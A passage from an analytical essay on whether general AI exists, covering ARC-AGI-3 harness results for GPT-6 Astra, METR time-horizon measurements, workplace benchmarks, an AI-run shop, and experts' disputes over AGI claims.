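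Oddly, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, half of what it scored with no extra reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. It may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while a model that thinks a little in private loses those thoughts after each move.

With effort set to none, the model presumably produced very little private reasoning for the Provider Adapter to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from summarising the history. The experiment is therefore best understood as changing how much of its earlier reasoning or observations the model could use.

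Later models show the same effect, though its size varies. Most of the newer Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the rest come from the foundation's own pages.

| Model | Released (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
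| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(The foundation's list does not label the harness behind Fable's 97.7%, but it must differ from the one behind the 81.2%.)

Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months.

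### Integration, or a handicap removed?

The harness comparison is good evidence about how abilities combine because the network and the games stayed the same. Astra could read a grid, guess a rule or plan a route equally well in both harnesses, so we would expect similar scores from a list of those abilities alone. The integration view predicts a large difference, because only one harness let Astra's plans use nearly everything it had found out earlier. Any practice on similar games was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the gap either.

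A sceptic could reply that the Standard harness handicapped the model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and the human testers didn't lose their thoughts after every move. A person who did would play badly, and we would blame amnesia, not poor integration. In that case, the harness took away one of Astra's abilities, memory, and the number of abilities explains the result as well as their integration does.

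This objection is partly right, but the Standard harness left Astra with some memory, since it could still read its recent moves and whatever it had chosen to write down. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the model, in each harness, to recall facts about earlier moves without having to use them. If the model recalled them equally well in both, the Standard harness mainly damaged the connection between memory and planning; if not, the harness mainly damaged the memory.

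Even if memory was responsible, the size of the loss supports the integration view. Losing memory is so damaging, as it was for Henry Molaison after his brain surgery, because other abilities depend on it. A simple count of abilities misses this dependence because it includes memory as just one item among many.

Memory was not enough by itself, though, and a better model seems to have mattered at least as much as a better memory. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with both of OpenAI's settings on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent, OpenClaw, that had memory and could run code but scored 5.2% on the same games in May 2026. Astra scored higher than both in the Standard harness, although it played the semi-private games. The foundation describes those games as harder than the public ones in its paper, but as easier in its current testing policy.

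The form of the memory may matter less. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that saved every board to a log file. Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test, searched the log as needed and solved every level. It could also write and run programs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the log alone.

A comparison between two weaker models also fits the integration view. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the original puzzles, and 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. In the games, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Two models that are similarly good at finding a rule in a still picture can therefore perform very differently when they also have to explore, remember and plan. But the foundation doesn't say which harness produced these scores, and Inkling may simply be bad at exploring, which the older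 puzzles did not test.

### How unfamiliar are the games?

Any claim about Astra's general intelligence depends on how new the games were to it, though the harness comparison does not. Developers have known the format since ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025. They could have written thousands of similar games and trained their models on them, even though the semi-private games stayed secret.

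Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as the previous record holder on ARC-AGI-3, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games.

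Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated failure, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 at some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He is right that one game is weak evidence. Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole, so practice on the format probably explains some but not all of its gain.

### Astra's notation and tools

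Astra kept track of each game in notes, using a shorthand it invented for that game, somewhere between algebra and computer code. "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn number, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. In a game about sliding parts of different colours, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan with three steps that have to happen in that order. Another line records which cell to click to work each control.

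A note like the sliding plan depends on several abilities. Astra had to recognise the parts in the picture, find out by experiment what the controls did, and work out the order of the moves. It wrote the results in shorthand that it could use later for planning, much like the common format that would let thirty separate programs share their results. Opus 4.7 had observed the equivalent facts in the paint game but never combined them.

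ARC Prize picked out these examples as impressive, but Astra's efficiency shows that they were not flukes. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought that even a successful model would need to explore much more.

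Astra was, however, much less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

The foundation also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program to find its way around. It then added one for fighting, another to predict where patrols would move, and a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. Each program extended what Astra had learned on earlier levels.

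### Does anything carry over to the next game?

Astra clearly uses lessons from earlier levels of a game on later ones, but it seems to keep nothing from one game to the next, as Forrester also observed. ARC Prize reports that Astra built a new set of tools for each game, and the Standard harness preserves notes only until the game ends. The human testers, by contrast, played about nine games in a session and could have improved as they went along.

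ARC Prize tried to make each game different from the rest, which might leave little to transfer, but games that pass its similarity check can still have a good deal in common. The check rejects a pair of games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. Suppose each solution takes 100 lines. The joint program would have to be 100 lines or fewer, so the two games would need almost identical solutions. If the solutions shared half their lines, the joint program would take 150 lines, which is only 25% shorter, and the pair would pass.

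Some developers save notes from one run for use in another. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports scores of 100% on the public games for agents that reused notes from earlier runs, including one model that received a different model's notes. But the earlier runs covered the same 25 games, so an agent could succeed by remembering the answers.

A proper test of transfer between games would let a model keep its notes from 54 games, then compare how many actions it and a copy without notes need to learn the 55th. If the model with notes needed fewer actions, that would be transfer. Until someone runs such a test, Astra's scores are strong evidence that it can combine its abilities in an unfamiliar game, but weak evidence that playing games makes it better at learning new ones.

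### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's results a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do. Others called Astra AGI, but ARC Prize declined to. When it released the games, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived.

Its main reason is that the games are a small and tidy sample of what people can learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal. Neither is true of most jobs, where someone also has to decide what is worth doing. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

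The foundation also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where no model has yet scored above 81.2%. This is a weaker reason, because a person whose private thoughts vanished after every move would probably fail too. The harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies.

Chollet said in the spring that rapid gains would mean real progress towards AGI. That is consistent with the foundation's caution, since progress towards AGI is not the same as reaching it. But models have mastered each version of ARC-AGI faster than the one before. They took more than five years to master the original puzzles, and about six months to go from under 1% to 99.9% in the games. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and intends it to test whether a system can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

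## Work in the real world, and the dispute over whether general AI exists

Most paid work requires more than the ARC games do. Workers have to find out what a client wants, fit their work into what others have built, and remember what the boss decided days earlier. If the integration view is right, models that combine their abilities badly should do worse at jobs than we would expect from their scores on separate skills. Current models mostly do worse, although poor integration isn't the only possible reason.

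### Astra's scores on different kinds of work

OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for the model on about forty benchmarks. Six of them show how much the results vary and how unevenly Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
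| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer (with partial credit) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | realistic office tasks | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | automating a workflow with several steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that the computer and office tests matter to the question of AGI because they require a model to keep to one goal through many decisions and corrections. Astra does much worse on them than on mathematics. This gap would be very strange in a person, since anyone who could solve nearly every Tier 4 problem could presumably learn to automate an office workflow.

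But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because some benchmarks are harder than others and OpenAI gives no human scores for these six. The changes from Sol to Astra are more informative. Astra scored more than twice as high as Sol on AutomationBench and nearly three times as high on Terminal-Bench Science, but about the same on LifeSciBench. If one ability determined all six scores, we would expect them to rise together, except where a model was already close to full marks. OpenAI also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", so some of the gains probably came from practice at particular kinds of work.

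### Succeeding half the time, or four times in five

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can handle. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the success rate from those times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them, since the model usually finishes much faster than a person.

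The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is a lot shorter.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success | 95% success (extrapolated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 4 minutes |
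| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes | about 5 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | about 16 hours | 4 hours | about 50 minutes |

This report calculated the last column from the other two. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which makes β about 0.8. The formula then implies that GPT-5 succeeds 19 times in 20 on tasks about 1/37 as long as its 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more tasks to measure high reliability accurately, so these are only a rough guide.

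Even the 50% figures are uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The figures for GPT-5 appeared in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The fall from 12 hours to 70 minutes appears in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, which mistakenly attributes both figures to GPT-6.

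In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software tasks aren't general intelligence. He is right about the bar, since nobody would keep an accountant who got half of all tax returns right unless checking a return took much less time than preparing one.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the gap between the two horizons. If GPT-5 made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes instead of 25. For Opus 4.6 it would be nearly four hours instead of 70 minutes. So some tasks must be far harder for the models than others of the same length. METR found this with GPT-5. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at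 another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### Week-long tasks and poor judgement

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

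The models did badly on the judgement tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

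Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics but is hard to apply to choosing a research question, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. The poor results may therefore reflect a lack of practice rather than an inability to combine skills. Few people could design a test that METR would use, so failing to design one doesn't make a model less general than an ordinary adult.

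OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

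The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The weaker results are mostly for work that has to fit into a large system other people built, which is roughly what the integration view would predict. But writing such code may also be harder than monitoring a run.

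METR's tests suggest that agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a working week, while OpenAI's records suggest they do so on tasks that take a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that, at 80% success, agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

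Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's professionals are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. If so, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. METR also warned long before Naam wrote that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so his criticism applies better to people who extrapolate from the chart than to the chart itself. The remaining gap still seems real to me only in the sense that both data sets agree in direction.

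Lee says real jobs are messier because one task depends on others, the goal can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, mentions an experiment that shows the effect. AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, with budgets of $3,000. They had most of the separate skills of a researcher and were capable at reviewing the literature, writing code, running experiments and producing papers, but they could not do the job. They kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and their papers earned scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

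The latest models may also be starting to contribute ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

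### An AI agent runs a shop

In the spring of 2026 the start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco. Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a rent of $7,500 a month for three years, so rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over thirteen months.

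Luna chose the stock and the interior design, advertised for staff, interviewed them and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it also failed to schedule anyone for the opening weekend and had to find someone at the last minute. It couldn't reproduce its logo, a simple smiley face, the same way twice. The founders helped with the lease and permits.

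In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and somebody had to remind it. Huxiu's essay says the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, fell behind on the rent and approved leave too readily.

Many new shops lose money, and the founders never expected a profit, so the losses are weak evidence on their own. The forgotten schedule and policy are stronger evidence, because Luna could write a policy and manage a schedule but didn't reliably use its earlier work in later tasks. A newer model might do better.

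### Robots that fold clothes

Robots can be extremely reliable at a limited range of physical tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a system that folded nine types of garment and succeeded 778 times, or 99.1% of the time. Its developers say that with a stronger base model, what the system learns from a small amount of their own data carries over to other places, and that it can learn a new behaviour from a single demonstration. If they are right, the system can transfer what it learns in a useful way.

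They also say that most of the remaining failures come from rare cases that turn up only after a robot has done the job many times. Folding nine types of garment is still a small part of housework. An old test of general intelligence, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Folding shirts well is a long way from that, though many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks and wouldn't require either.

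### Brockman and Huang say that AGI is here

At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later say that AGI was created around then, perhaps with Astra. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also reports that he considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

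Both men have an interest in the claim, since Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips it runs on. Earlier in the year, Huang had also declared that AGI had been achieved, using a very modest definition of it as an agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon loses popularity. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World.

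OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, and its leaders disagreed about how close the company was. Huxiu's essay reports that shortly before the launch Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI was not quite there, while Mark Chen, its head of research, said it was 80% of the way there. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

For years the term "AGI" had legal consequences for OpenAI. If its board declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft, its main investor, would lose rights to later technology. According to the essay, in April 2026 the two companies replaced this condition with fixed dates. When a journalist asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the contract and was now more of a guiding idea.

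### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

The proposals vary widely. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether it can do the jobs people are paid to do. Others require a machine to attend university as a student, or to create something its designers can't explain. The Society found relevant evidence for Astra in mathematics, computer use, science and unfamiliar games, but nobody had tested it directly on several other proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, the Society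 could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI's technology can do, but it doesn't count as one of Astra's abilities.

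This is right about Astra, but less decisive about whether general AI exists in any form. Drexler and the proponents of patchwork AGI would count several systems together if they could pass work to one another. In this case one model did pass its result to another, though people may have arranged it. Even on their view, it would be a mistake to list the best result from every separate system as evidence of general AI, because disconnected systems can't pass work to one another.

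### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus gave the most specific reply to Huang. He wrote that announcing AGI without defining it muddies the debate, and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions despite real progress in areas such as programming, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). He referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on at the end of 2024 for a bet about the state of AI at the end of 2027:

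- follow a new film, including when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions;
- read a new novel and answer questions about the characters and their motives;
- write lively short biographies and obituaries without making anything up;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description;
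- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize;
- turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AGI Society says they regarded success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus estimates Astra might manage one or two. The video games and the proofs look like the best candidates, given Astra's results in the ARC games and its work on Navier–Stokes.

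The list is more useful than a slogan because two people who disagreed about AI settled on it in advance. Several of the tasks also test whether a system can combine abilities. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing, memory and an understanding of other people at once. But the threshold is far above ordinary human level. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that did only the other seven would fall one short of passing, and nearly everyone alive would fail too. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but a system could fail and still be as general as an ordinary person.

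### Other answers

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. Such a failure would show that Astra doesn't match every human cognitive ability, but a system can fail at some easy cognitive tasks and still be competent at most others.

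Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejects the question in its present form. She points out that what counts as "economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She argues that without a stable definition, a high benchmark score shows only that a model is good at that benchmark.

Two veterans of AGI research told Musser that Astra isn't AGI. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from much less than the entire internet, which is close to Chollet's view. Ben Goertzel said that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first objection is odd, because a machine that does what a capable person does, only faster, is roughly what researchers used to mean by human-level AI. Astra has also gone further in places, such as helping to prove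 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best result of 240.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a related objection in 2025, before Astra existed. He said that models that win medals in mathematics shouldn't also make mistakes in school mathematics, and that these models couldn't keep learning. Balance and lasting learning are separate problems, so developers could fix one without fixing the other.

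Marcus and Brockman also disagree about how to build a general system. Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that speech, images and text can come from essentially one model with small adjustments. Marcus replies that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and he favours systems that join several methods. Their dispute is over whether a single network can integrate different abilities, and neither man is defending a mere collection of them.

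The strongest published case that general AI has arrived came out in February 2026, seven months before Astra. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. They pointed out that no person is perfect or can do everything, and that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do. They argued that the language models of the time were generally intelligent by the same standard.

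Critics do often demand more of machines than of people, but this argument works best for breadth. When a colleague does something well, we also assume they will remember it next month and be better at similar work, which we can't assume about a model.

### What surveys of researchers asked

Surveys can't settle the dispute, partly because respondents to the best-known ones weren't asked whether AGI already exists. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another was when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

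An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The survey can't show whether researchers gave such different dates because they think doing every task separately is much easier than combining the tasks into a job. The wording could have affected their answers in other ways.

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report by the main American AI association, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, and people can disagree about what counts as a current approach. Both surveys also predate the 2026 models, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

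### Is any existing program general?

The claim that no existing program is general was easy to defend in 2020. GPT-3, the best language model of that year, could translate, answer trivia questions and add two-digit numbers, but it couldn't look at a picture or run a program, and it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Whether the claim is still true depends on what "general" means.

| Sense | In 2020 | In December 2026 |
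| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | true | false for cognitive work at a computer |
| Balance | true | probably still true |
| Combination | true | false for many well-defined tasks, contested for open-ended work |
| Transfer | true, apart from limited cases such as related languages | contested |
| Lasting learning | true | still largely true |

(The table omits the common factor, which describes a population of systems.)

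The statement has failed most clearly when generality means the number of abilities. Astra does mathematics, programming, office work and legal drafting, and it scored 0.84 at transcribing printed string quartets, up from its predecessor's 0.19. Such a system is hard to call narrow in any ordinary sense. Someone could still require it to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which is the standard for the "competent" row of the DeepMind grid. Astra may well meet that standard, but OpenAI publishes too few human scores to show it.

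The statement probably still holds. METR found that tasks of similar length can be trivial or impossible for the same model, and OpenAI's agents are three times as successful at watching a training run as at writing serving code. People's abilities are uneven too, but an adult who could do research mathematics and forgot last week's rules would seem seriously ill.

The ability to combine skills has changed the most since 2020. Huxiu's essay describes how Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who had early access to Astra, got it to build a walk-through Library of Alexandria. The project needed programming, historical research, design and storytelling, which earlier models could do separately but not combine. OpenAI also asked two models to make a website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for more than 13 minutes without asking a question, while Astra stopped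 after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into, the missing fact on which the rest of the work depended.

These are selected examples, and most come from OpenAI or people it gave early access to. Together with the ARC games, though, they make it hard to argue that no program combines its abilities. The best counterevidence comes from the six-day research projects and Luna's shop, where the agents had to decide what was worth doing and stick to earlier decisions for days or months.

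Transfer is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what the leading models were trained on. In the experiments on smaller models, training in one subject sometimes improved performance in another, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made it worse. Astra's uneven gains over Sol fit that pattern. General programs exist if generality requires only some transfer between different tasks, but there is no good evidence that they exist if it requires learning in one field to help in most others.

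Whether a program is capable of lasting learning depends on whether the harness counts as part of it. OpenAI's Codex lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job, so the whole system can retain facts that the network alone would lose. But a stored fact is useful only if the system looks it up at the right moment. Luna, for example, didn't apply its own staff policy until somebody reminded it.
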